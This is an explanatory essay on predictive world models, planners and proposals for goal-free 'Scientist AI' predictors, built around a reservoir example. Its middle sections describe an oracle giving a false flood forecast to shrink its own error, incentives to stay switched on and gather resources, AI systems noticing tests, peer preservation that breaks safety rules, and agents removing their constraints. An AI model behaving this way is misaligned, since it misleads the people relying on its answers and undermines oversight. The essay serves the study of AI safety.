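# Predictive world models without goals, and their use in planning

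## World models, planners and chance

A predictive world model gives probabilities for what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. Engineers write some of these models by hand, as hydrologists do for rivers, and train others on recorded data. The model only predicts, so a person or program has to query it about possible actions, compare the results and then act. Some AI safety researchers propose keeping these roles separate by building very capable predictors with no goals of their own (roughly, no process selects their outputs for the effects those outputs have on the world) and leaving the choice of action to a separate planner or to people.

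The phrase "world model" goes back to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. It now covers products with little in common. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds software for generating 3D scenes, sorts them by output. Renderers produce pictures for people to look at, simulators produce the state of the world, and planners produce actions. The useful meaning for planning is an older, narrower one from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and reward. In that field, a world model predicts how actions change the state of the world, and a planner compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one.

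### The transition rule and the reservoir

A state, written s, is a complete description of the situation at one moment. An action, written a, is something the planner can do. The transition rule

T(s′ | s, a)

gives the probability that the next state will be s′ when the present state is s and the planner takes action a. For any fixed s and a, these probabilities sum to 1. Where a single s′ gets all the probability, the world is deterministic. Where several share it, the world is stochastic: one action in one situation can have several results.

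*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the true transition rule whose error stays within a fixed bound. The environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. It has no reward function, so nothing in it ranks one state above another.

For example, a reservoir operator who expects a storm can hold the water or release some. Holding it gives a full supply with probability 0.9 and a flood in the valley below with probability 0.1. Releasing some guarantees a partial supply. To choose, she also needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. The scores here are made up for illustration.

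| Action | Result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Full supply | 0.9 | 100 |
| Hold | Flood | 0.1 | −500 |
| Release some | Partial supply | 1 | 70 |

The probabilities come from the world model. The utilities come from the operator, and no amount of hydrology would supply them. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

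EU(a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · u(s′), summed over all s′.

Holding scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 40, and releasing scores 70, so she releases. If the valley below were an empty meadow, she might score a flood at 0. Holding would then score 90, so she would hold. The storm, the dam and the transition rule are the same in both cases.

The standard justification for ranking actions by their average score, and not by (say) their worst result, is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) presents in *Math for AI Safety* to mathematicians new to the field. The theorem places four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles: the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. An agent that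 meets all four chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the −500 means nothing in isolation. The drop from partial supply to flood is nineteen times the drop from full supply to partial, so releasing has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of a flood from holding is above 0.05.

Most real problems take more than one decision. A policy, written π(a | h), is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, from the history h of everything the planner has observed and done so far. "Release whenever the flood probability from holding is above 0.05" is a policy. "Release for six hours, then hold for six" is a fixed list of actions, and it stays the same whatever the sky does. Together, a policy and a transition rule determine the probability of every possible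 course of events, or trajectory τ. If the planner can see the state directly, that probability is

P(τ) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | h₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The T factors belong to the world model and the π factors to whoever is acting. The expected utility of a policy is the average of u(τ) over trajectories, weighted by P(τ). Planning in the full sense means looking for a policy that makes this average high.

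### One turn of the planning loop

Nobody can search every possible policy for running a real reservoir, let alone for controlling a robot or a computer desktop. Practical planners use a shortcut called propose–simulate–score in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that predict in text.

Suppose the operator has handed the job to a program. At noon the program proposes two candidates, hold and release. It queries the world model about each and gets the probabilities in the table. It scores the candidates at 40 and 70, chooses release, and opens the gates. An hour later it takes new readings from the gauges and the weather radar and repeats the process. If the storm has turned away, the flood probability for holding may have fallen to 0.02. Holding would then score 88 (ignoring the little water already lost), and the program would close the gates.

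Control engineers use the same method over longer periods. They plan many steps ahead, carry out only the first, and then plan again from what they observe. Each observation replaces a prediction, which limits how far the model's errors can build up. This doesn't protect the operator if the first step is irreversible.

The proposing step deserves more attention than it gets, because a planner can only choose among the actions on its list. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested proposals on 3,000 recorded steps of phone use, with up to three proposed actions per step. At least one proposal matched the recorded correct action on only 56.1 percent of the steps. Even perfect prediction and scoring could not have raised the match rate above that figure.

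Developers can also use a world model before they deploy the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning from two other uses. The model can generate imagined experience for training a policy, which may later act without querying the model, or it can test or rank policies that someone else has built. Imagined experience is already used on a large scale in software. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict how terminals, web pages, phones and other environments respond to an action, then used those models as simulated environments for training AI agents.

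### Chance in the world and ignorance about the model

The 0.1 in the reservoir example could mean two things. Storms of this kind may flood the valley one time in ten, and further study would not make the figure more precise. Or the operator may have two hydrological models that give flood probabilities of 0.02 and 0.18, which average to 0.1, and no reason to trust either more. Wang and colleagues use the standard terms, calling randomness in the environment aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the model epistemic uncertainty.

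For a single storm, the difference does not affect the choice, since holding scores 40 either way. Over ten storms, it matters. If the risk is pure chance, an operator who holds every time avoids a flood with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. If one of the two models is right and she does not know which, the probability is the average of 0.98¹⁰ and 0.82¹⁰, about 0.48. She is then more likely to see no floods, but also more likely to see several.

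Evidence can reduce ignorance about the model through Bayes' rule. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence, here one half for each model. The posterior is each prior probability multiplied by the probability that model assigned to what happened, with the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the operator holds and the valley floods. Multiplying each model's prior by its flood probability gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for the optimistic model and 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for the pessimistic one, so their posteriors are 0.1 and 0.9. Her flood probability for the next such storm rises from 0.1 to 0.164. A dry night would have lowered it to about 0.093. If the 0.1 had been pure chance, with the true rate already known, neither result would have changed it.

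Levine points out that a planner can handle both kinds of uncertainty with the same method. It treats the unknown parameters of T as a fixed, hidden part of the state, so it also learns the dynamics through its ordinary updating of beliefs about the state. This is mathematically convenient, but it makes it easy to lose track of which part of a reported probability could change with more data.

### Observing an action and setting it

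The number can also be wrong for a reason that more data does not fix. Suppose a severe storm comes on one night in ten, and the valley floods exactly when the storm is severe and the operator has held the water back. Earlier operators were good at judging from the sky whether a storm would be severe, and they released water on 80 percent of the severe nights and 20 percent of the others. The log records their gate decisions and whether the valley flooded, but not what they saw in the sky.

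Over 1,000 nights, those operators held on 20 severe nights and 720 mild ones. The log therefore shows 20 floods in 740 nights of holding, a rate of 2.7 percent. Now let a planner without their eye for weather hold every night. It gets all 100 severe storms with the gates shut, and the rate is 10 percent. The notation for the difference comes from the theory of causation:

P(flood | hold) = 0.027, but P(flood | do(hold)) = 0.1.

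The plain bar means that someone observed the action. The do() means that something set the action from outside, which is called an intervention. In Levine's account, an intervention replaces the usual mechanism behind a variable with a chosen value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine need not. Holding was a sign of a mild night only because of who was doing it.

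A planner sets its actions, so it needs the do() version. In this example, using 0.027 in place of 0.1 reverses the decision, because holding then appears to score about 84 and the planner holds when it should have released. If the model's state includes the look of the sky, the two probabilities agree again, because no remaining factor influenced both the earlier operators' choice and the flood. The transition rule in a planner is therefore best read as T(s′ | s, do(a)), but a model trained on records of other people's actions can be read this way only if the records contain what those people were reacting to.

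### Two systems in use

Robots already plan with learned models of this kind. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, builds on the earlier video model *V-JEPA 2* (2025). It trains a predictor on 15,022 hours of video from twelve kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with records of the robots' actions. The model takes recent camera images (as numerical features, not raw pixels), the arm's position and a candidate action, and predicts the features of the next image. It can forecast the results of a sequence of actions by using its own predictions as input.

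A separate search procedure chooses the actions. People give it one photograph of the finished task. It samples action sequences, runs each through the model, and looks for the one whose predicted final image is closest to the photograph. On a real robot arm, the largest version of the model succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at grasping an object, 50 percent at lifting one, and 27 percent at picking one up and placing it.

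RoboJEPA is deterministic. For each action, it returns one prediction without probabilities, which limits its use when outcomes depend on chance. Its training penalises absolute error, which is lowest in expectation when the prediction is the median. A model trained the same way on the reservoir, where nine outcomes in ten are a full supply, would forecast a full supply. The forecast would omit the flood, so a planner could not take it into account.

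In a world model of computer use, the state is the screen and the actions are clicks and keystrokes. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where a wrong click can corrupt a document and undo does not always repair it. A language model that also reads images takes the current screenshot and a candidate action and writes a short description of what would change. An image-editing model then draws the resulting screen.

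A separate AI agent, which the researchers did not train, proposes actions and chooses among them. Asked to add a password to an Excel workbook, the agent proposed clicking on several items, including "Title" and "Protect Workbook". The world model predicted the screen that would follow each click, and the agent picked "Protect Workbook". The benefit across the tests was small. Task scores rose from 0.456 to 0.472 with GPT-4o as the agent and from 0.390 to 0.419 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Much of such gains may come from the scoring step, since Tang and colleagues found that predicted phone screens added almost nothing once they had trained the component that ranks the actions.

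Some systems use the same model to predict and to choose. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for shared company systems, where trying out a deletion in one plan would spoil the data for every other plan. The simulator sends read-only queries to the real system and predicts what an action would return, without carrying it out. The same language model proposes actions, predicts their results and judges the finished plans, in separate steps.

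## What it means for a predictive model to have no goals

Scientist AI is a proposed predictor that would be very capable and have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as lacking situational awareness and any persistent goal that could drive a long-term plan. "No goals" can refer to how a model arrives at an answer, how its developers selected it, what it remembers, or how much freedom its task leaves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements of all four kinds. Each requirement rules out a different failure, and a model can meet some without meeting the others.

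### Four properties

The property closest to the everyday meaning of "no goals" is that the model's answers depend only on evidence. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the prior, the class of models and the data determine every answer, and no score for the answer's effects influences it. Suppose the reservoir operator asks how likely a flood is if she holds the water back. Such a model gives the same number whether that number will lead her to open the gates or leave them shut. This rules out strategic answers, such as an inflated risk meant to get the gates opened. The model may still predict that hearing "0.1" will make her release water, as long as that prediction doesn't influence the 0.1. The model can also make mistakes, and people can use a correct answer to cause harm.

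In consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) states that the resulting model can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not raise its training objective. Training therefore cannot teach the model to manipulate people by rewarding manipulation. The rule also forbids developers from keeping whichever version made the smallest errors after release, because a version can lower its errors by influencing events. The rule cannot guarantee that answers depend only on evidence, because training might still produce a goal-directed model by accident or copy goals from human writing.

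A stateless predictor's output depends only on the current query, and it keeps no writable memory of earlier ones. It therefore cannot carry out a plan that requires keeping its own records, such as reporting accurate risks until the operator trusts it and then misleading her. This protection is limited because the same trained weights answer every query, so a fixed tendency to understate the risk at one particular dam would skew thousands of answers in the same direction without any need for memory. A query can also include a transcript of earlier answers, which supplies the record the predictor doesn't keep. Bengio and colleagues count statelessness only as a further mitigation.

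The last property is a unique target, meaning that exactly one assignment of probabilities to queries, the Bayesian posterior, minimizes the training objective. When an objective rates two answers equally, something else has to decide between them, which could be a preference about effects. For example, "Name a plan that avoids a flood" has many correct answers, while "How likely is a flood under this plan?" has only one, given the prior and the data. The exception is self-fulfilling answers, where several different figures would each be correct once announced. The design leaves that choice to the scaffold, the explicit program code around the predictor. Real training also stops short of the minimum, and many different predictors share any given level of error above it, so the unique minimum does not determine which predictor the developers will get.

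### A weather model and a chess evaluator

A weather model's answers depend only on evidence, since it computes tomorrow's rain from today's readings. It often carries state from one run to the next, because forecasting centres commonly start each run by combining new observations with the previous short-range forecast. That state describes the atmosphere and contains no goal.

Forecasters also compare versions of a model by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be, which strictly speaking violates consequence-invariant training. This does no harm with rain forecasts, because they don't affect rainfall, but it might with flood forecasts, because operators open gates when a flood is predicted and can thereby change the flooding.

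*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and a classifier that only fits observations as not goal-directed. A critic in an online forum discussion of the paper objected that relabeling a classifier's outputs is enough to make a system goal-directed by this standard. Someone could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality and then play whichever move gets the top grade. The outputs would now be called "moves" and the system would play to win, even though nothing inside the classifier had changed.

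The objection defeats any claim that a model without goals stays harmless whatever system it is part of. Whether the evaluator and the move-picker together make an agent is a separate question. The objection is weaker against the claim that the evaluator's own answers depend only on evidence, which can be tested by having the program play the lowest-graded move and telling the evaluator about the change. An evaluator that only grades moves would still give good moves high grades, and the program would lose. An evaluator that aimed at winning would reverse its grades so that the program kept winning.

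Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat. If it is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools the room it was built to warm. It therefore works toward its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed.

How the evaluator learned to grade matters too. Fitting it to recorded games is consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of its outputs don't shape it. If it had instead played its own moves and been rewarded for each win, those effects would have shaped it, although they would have been limited to the game.

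Agency comes in degrees, and one participant in the same forum discussion ranked training methods by how much of it they involve. At the top is a system that takes many actions a second for years and gets its reward from a company's share price. Reinforcement learning for chatbots ranks well below that, and training that scores each output directly is at the bottom. Methods near the bottom seem less likely to produce an agent by accident. However, another participant pointed out that they may need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could bring back some of the agency, so the net effect is an open question.

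### A language model that predicts a schemer

If a language model is asked to continue a story in which an engineer hides a fault in a dam from the operator, an accurate continuation will be deceptive, because such a character would write deceptive things. Bengio and colleagues hold that a predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. The engineer in the story chooses words for their effect on the operator, while the model's probabilities depend on what characters like the engineer tend to write. But if someone pastes the continuation into a real email, it still deceives the recipient, and none of the four properties prevents this.

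Generating long text also undermines statelessness. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Even if every prediction is stateless, the growing text can carry the engineer's scheme from one prediction to the next.

The model might also imitate people when nobody has asked it to play a character. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour by current systems, such as peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. Consequence-invariance alone would not prevent this, because training on a fixed collection of human writing already does not reward the model for the effects of its answers.

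Some writers on AI safety forums use the term "goal agnostic" for a system that can't be described as having preferences about the outside world that hold whatever its input. A thermostat with an adjustable dial trivially qualifies, but one with its dial fixed at 22 degrees does not. A language model's prompt works like the dial, since one prompt can make the model act as a schemer and another can make it write a weather report.

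This criterion is too easy to meet on its own. A machine with a two-way switch, inert in one position and malicious in the other, meets it because no preference holds in both positions. The forum definition therefore also requires bad behaviour to have negligible probability by default. A predictor of very varied text might satisfy this, since few prompts call for a dangerous character. But anyone who looks for those prompts can find them, and a model conditioned on one is no longer goal agnostic.

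### An oracle that aims at small errors

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If its goal is to keep its future errors small, it can do so by giving answers that change the events it predicts. A predictor that only minimizes its errors on a fixed archive can't lower them this way, because its answers can't change events that have already been recorded.

Suppose there are only a few sheds below the dam, so the operator scores a flood at −50 instead of −500. If she holds the water, the true probability of a flood is still 0.1. Holding scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85 and releasing scores 70, so she should hold. She asks the oracle "Will the valley flood tonight?" and takes the answer as the risk of holding.

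| Oracle's answer | How holding looks to her | What she does | Oracle's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | 85 | Holds | 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 |
| 0.21 (false) | 68.5 | Releases | 0.21² ≈ 0.044 |

The false answer halves the oracle's error, because releasing makes the night predictable. It also lowers her expected utility by 15 points. This oracle's answers do not depend only on the evidence. Developers who kept whichever version had the smallest error after release would select for this behaviour.

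Over a longer period, the same goal of accuracy would also give the oracle reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Bengio and colleagues address the objection that the usual arguments about persistent goals apply to accuracy too. They respond by excluding errors measured after deployment from training.

One proposal from forum discussions is an oracle that never models the effects of its own answer. It searches its world model for a fixed number of steps and reports a best guess. It can't deliberately manipulate a listener, because that requires working out how the answer will affect them. Its proponent said that how to build one is an open question. A capable predictor is likely to form hypotheses about systems like itself, so it may be hard to keep it from modeling the effects of its answers.

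The blind spot also makes forecasts less accurate when the answers affect what happens. If the village is back in the valley, a flood again scores −500 and the operator releases water whenever the risk is above 0.05. The blind oracle forecasts tonight's flood risk as if she will hold the water, and gives 0.1. She releases it, and there is no flood. Over a hundred such storms, the oracle forecasts about ten floods and none occurs. Asking "Will it flood if I hold?" fixes this case, because the question specifies her action. A price forecast that thousands of traders will read is harder to fix. Bengio and colleagues want such a forecast to allow for how the market will react to it, so their predictor models the effects of its answers. This preserves accuracy, but safety then depends on those effects never having shaped which answers the predictor gives.

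### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps predict its behavior. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much ascribing goals helps.

The calculation starts with a decision D and a candidate utility function U. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, it finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Together these reference policies, Π_U, cover clumsy as well as skilled pursuit of U. The measure takes the one that best predicts the system's actual policy π and compares it with guessing at random:

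MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Pa_D is whatever the decision can depend on, |D| is the number of options, and E_π averages over what the system actually does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best reference policy has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

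A system scores zero for goal-directedness towards any utility function it cannot influence, so a rain forecaster is not goal-directed towards rain. In a small simulated grid with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as the agent's choices became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

Flood forecasts do influence floods, and the measure can then fail to distinguish truthful forecasting from pursuing a goal. Suppose a forecaster sees whether a storm is severe and truthfully announces "high risk" or "low risk". The operator releases water on "high" and holds it on "low", and the valley floods only if she holds it in a severe storm. Each announcement then leads to the best available result by her utilities, so the truthful forecaster scores 0.69 towards her utility function, the same as the perfect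 mouse. A forecaster that aimed only to maximize her utility would make the same announcements.

The truthful forecaster and the one steering for her utility behave differently if she swaps her responses and tells them so. In a severe storm, the truthful forecaster still says "high", and the valley floods, whereas the other switches words. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that watching behaviour under interventions may separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. The test is limited by the range of swaps that somebody thinks to try. It could also fail if a system recognises that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report that current AI systems can do.

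The result also depends heavily on which variables the researchers measure. Any policy that never randomises looks maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model against the text it writes reveals little. A system that aims at something nobody measured can score misleadingly low. More fundamentally, Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of world model and goal. An operator who holds back water during a storm may think a flood is unlikely, or she may not mind one. Examining a network's internal computations could reveal more than observing its behaviour, but MacDermott and colleagues considered that research to be at a very early stage.

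### What capable agents must know

If the goal is given, an agent's behaviour can reveal its world model. Richens and colleagues proved this for a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives ("this or that"), and the depth n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

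The agent need not be perfect. For every goal ψ of depth at most n, it has to satisfy the regret bound

P(ψ achieved | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(ψ achieved | best possible policy).

With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 50 percent of the time.

To extract a transition probability, the researchers offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Take the probability P that holding in a storm causes a flood, which is 0.1. Both goals require the agent to return to the same starting state and hold, 99 times in all. One succeeds if at most r of the attempts end in a flood, and the other if more than r do. When r is 0, "more than r" is the better bet. As r rises, an optimal agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of floods, which is 10. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1. Nobody has to flood a valley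 99 times, because the method only reads which goal the policy would pursue for each r. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so its choices confine the median to a range. The error in the extracted probability P̂ obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and depth 100. Increasing the depth to 1,000 lowers the bound to 0.014. Even with δ = 0.9, where the agent may fail at nine-tenths of what is achievable, the bound at depth 1,000 is 0.042, so greater depth can make up for a high failure rate.

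The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for the agent with δ = 0.1 and depth 100 is 0.0047, nearly five times P. A generally capable agent can therefore still have a poor estimate of how likely a rare disaster is.

The researchers also tried a version of the method on agents they trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

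Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal must come true immediately after the first action, even an optimal policy gives no information about the size of the transition probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best. For example, an operator who cares only about having a full reservoir in the next hour will hold back the water whether the chance of a flood is 0.1 or 0.3, so an observer can't tell from her choice which it is.

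The theorem's proof starts from a policy and its goals and recovers the transition rule. It does not show that a good enough world model must contain an agent. To get a policy from a transition rule, someone has to supply a goal and a planning procedure, as the reservoir operator had to. The theorem also does not show that a capable agent uses its world model to plan, only that its policy contains the information in that model. However, an accurate model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective, so anyone who has one can build an agent by adding an objective and a search procedure.

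### Whether training to act weakens prediction

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found signs that training a model to act makes it worse at predicting. The paper compared base language models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards answers for their effect on human raters, so it is not consequence-invariant.

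The test measured how well models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families predicted real text in nine collections. The RLHF versions did consistently worse, even on chat data that resembled their training data. Further training on text from each collection did not close the gap.

The proposed explanation is that an agent must be able to rely on its own future behaviour. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the RLHF models kept repeating the same phrases in the same order, as if filling in an outline. On their own text, these models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. The more probability an agent gives to its own habits, the less it has left for the many other things that people write.

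This evidence comes from a few older models and one kind of training. Levine describes how developers have since added further stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers. A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues also counts against a general conflict between acting and predicting, because it shows that agents that succeed at long sequences of goals must encode accurate transition probabilities in their policies.

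The two results are compatible because they concern different predictions. A policy can contain the information needed to predict a reservoir while its word probabilities describe what it would write, not what a stranger would. This is a problem for developers who want forecasts, because an agent's answers may not reflect the knowledge it contains. Li and colleagues suggest that general systems might combine an agent with a separate world model instead of relying on the agent both to act and to predict.

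## How a stochastic world model changes what an objective is

Developers who separate the world model from the agent still have to give the planner an objective. If every action had one certain result, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst would be enough, because the planner could take the action that leads to the best outcome within reach. When an action can have several results, it also matters how much better one outcome is than another.

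### From a ranking to a scale

The reservoir operator ranks a full supply above a partial one, and a partial supply above a flood. Many sets of scores produce that ranking. Here are two, for a storm in which holding the water has a 0.1 probability of flooding the valley.

| Scores for full, partial, flood | Holding | Releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Hold |
| 1, 0.95, 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Release |

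The two sets give the same ranking but lead to opposite choices. Both are earlier scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first comes from the valley with only a few sheds (100, 70, −50), and the second from the valley with a village (100, 70, −500).

The ranking doesn't show how far a partial supply falls below a full one. Two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, completeness and transitivity, only let an agent rank outcomes. The other two, continuity and independence, concern chance. Continuity requires that if L is no worse than K and no better than M, some probability p makes the gamble "K with probability p, otherwise M" exactly as good as L. Such gambles can be used to measure utility on a scale where a flood scores 0 and a full supply scores 1. If the operator is indifferent between a guaranteed partial supply and a gamble with a 0.2 risk of flood and a 0.8 chance of full supply,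 a partial supply scores 0.8 for her. If she is indifferent when the risk is 0.05, it scores 0.95. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order unchanged.

Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent whose preferences violate completeness or transitivity may have no best action. An agent whose preferences violate continuity or independence can still choose, but its choices may shift in unintuitive ways as the probabilities change. Hibbard concludes that the first two conditions are enough for anyone willing to derive preferences among gambles from scores for outcomes. But as the reservoir example shows, infinitely many sets of scores give the right order of outcomes, so someone has to choose which set to use.

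A carelessly chosen objective has odd results. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) models an agent that runs a car factory and maximises expected reward. If the reward is the number of cars produced, the agent will accept a bet that either quadruples production or ends it whenever the chance of winning exceeds 25 percent. Holtman suggests adding a discount for unpredictability. Using the square root of the number of cars as the reward would also help, because the agent would then require better than even odds.

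### A cap on risk

When outcomes are uncertain, people often state a goal with a limit on risk instead, such as getting as much water as possible while keeping the flood probability at or below 5 percent. This avoids having to score how bad a flood is, which is attractive when lives are at stake. In the storm above, the cap forbids holding under either set of scores. It also stays at 5 percent in a drought, when a partial supply might score only 0.5 and an expected-utility planner would accept any flood risk up to 50 percent.

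A cap on flood probability violates independence, and it can stop the operator from carrying out her own plan. Suppose she scores a full supply 1, a partial supply 0.8 and a flood 0. At noon the storm has an even chance of arriving, and if it misses, the supply will be partial whatever she does. The plan to hold the water if the storm arrives has a flood probability of 0.05, so the cap permits it, and it scores 0.85, against 0.8 for releasing. In the evening the storm arrives. Holding now has a flood probability of 0.1, so the cap forbids it, even though she had allowed for the storm's arrival when she made the plan.

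Haviv published an example of this kind in 1996, in which a policy that is optimal at the start stops being optimal at a state it leads to. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) fixes this by adjusting the limit over time to cover only what the planner still controls. The operator's evening allowance would then be 0.1, because the branch without a storm used up none of the original 0.05, and she would hold. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead applies the original limit again at every later history. She would then release, and would plan at noon to do so. The choice of fix depends on whether the 5 percent is a limit for the whole day or for each decision, and "at most 5 percent" could mean either.

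Under a cap on risk, choosing at random can also beat every fixed action that meets the cap. If the storm is certain to come, holding with probability one half brings the flood probability to exactly 0.05 and scores 0.85, which is better than always releasing. An expected-utility planner never gains from randomising, because a random mixture only averages the scores of its parts. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that optimal policies under a risk limit generally randomise and depend on the starting state. Applying the limit at every history removes the need to randomise, because each action that might be selected then has to meet the limit by itself, and the planner can just take the best of them.

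Another problem is that the limit is separate from what the agent maximises. Hibbard warns that an agent maximising utility under constraints will choose actions that remove the constraints, if it can.

### What a forecast is worth

Chance also changes the form of a plan. A fixed list of decisions no longer determines a single path of states, so a policy has to replace it, as *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) explains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example with two decisions, each "up" or "down". Going down first earns 20 whatever follows. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. The second move must be up in one state and down in the other to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. If the planner has to fix both moves in advance, going up first earns only 15 on average, so it should go down. If it can observe the state before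 its second move, it should go up, because it is then sure to earn 30.

The look is worth 10 to this planner, although its utility function has no term for looking. The value of information is the expected utility with the information minus the expected utility without it. An operator with the scores 1, 0.8 and 0 gets 0.9 by always holding. With a perfect storm forecast, she would hold on nine nights in ten, release on the other, and get 0.98, so the forecast is worth 0.08. With a radar that sounds an alarm for 80 percent of severe storms and 10 percent of mild ones, she would release at every alarm and get 0.946, so the radar is worth 0.046. Neither would be worth anything if she already knew what the weather would do.

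The online textbook ArtInt works through a weather problem in which perfect information raises expected utility from 77 to 91, so no weather sensor can be worth more than 14. Information also can't be worth less than zero, because an agent can always ignore it.

When an objective caps the probability of a bad outcome, better information can lower the average score. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which partial information has negative value and perfect information is worse still. The same can happen with a reservoir. Suppose the operator scores 1 for keeping it full and 0.8 for keeping it partly full, and floods matter only through the 5 percent cap. Storms that would flood the valley come on 4 percent of nights, so without a forecast she may hold the water every night and score 1. Now she gets a warning system that recognises a quarter of those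 storms. On the nights it does, holding would mean a certain flood, so the cap forbids it and her average falls to 0.998. With a perfect forecast, she must release water on all the dangerous nights, and her average falls to 0.992.

The valley is safer in both cases, but the score doesn't penalize floods within the cap, so each warning leaves her worse off by that measure. Management scientists argued for years over whether this was a real dilemma. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau gives a numerical example of how hard it is to explain the value of information in problems with such caps. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds a similar condition for agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Information cannot hurt if the agent may follow a policy that ignores the signal, but it can hurt when the agent has to act on it.

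### When steering is worth anything

The gain from choosing action a over action b is

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ [ T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b) ] · u(s′), summed over all s′.

If the two actions give the same probabilities, every term is zero. If the operator raises a levee so that holding floods the valley with probability 0.04 instead of 0.1, her score rises from 0.9 to 0.96. She can't make a storm milder, so she gains nothing by trying, however much the storm matters to her. Knowing how severe it will be would still raise her score by 0.08.

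*Agent Incentives* (2021) turns this into a test on causal diagrams. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it would use its decision to influence that variable as a means to utility. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, and the size of the incentive depends on the probabilities and scores.

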